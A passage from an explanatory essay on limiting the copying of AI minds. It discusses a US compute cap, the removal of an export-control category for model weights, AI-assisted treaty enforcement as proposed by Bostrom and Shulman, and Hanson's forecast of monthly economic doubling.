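The limit equals about 760 H100 chips, which could run some 11,000 copies, so even this rule would miss many small operations. The rule also depends on American control over technology that other countries want, and most governments that capped copying would have no such power over their neighbours. Stored minds are also easier to send abroad than chips. The same rule formally removed an American export-control category for model weights, the stored numbers from which a copy of an AI model starts.

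A treaty could set a common cap, but each country would worry that the others were cheating. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs could help enforce treaties. The less expert country might design the AI and the more expert one might inspect it, which would make it harder for the more expert country to hide a flaw. This would fail if the less expert country could not build a capable enough AI.

Bostrom and Shulman are less sure that AI would help countries agree on a treaty in the first place. Hanson forecasts that an economy of copied minds would double every month. At that rate, a country that stayed out of the treaty for a year could grow its economy about 4,000-fold.
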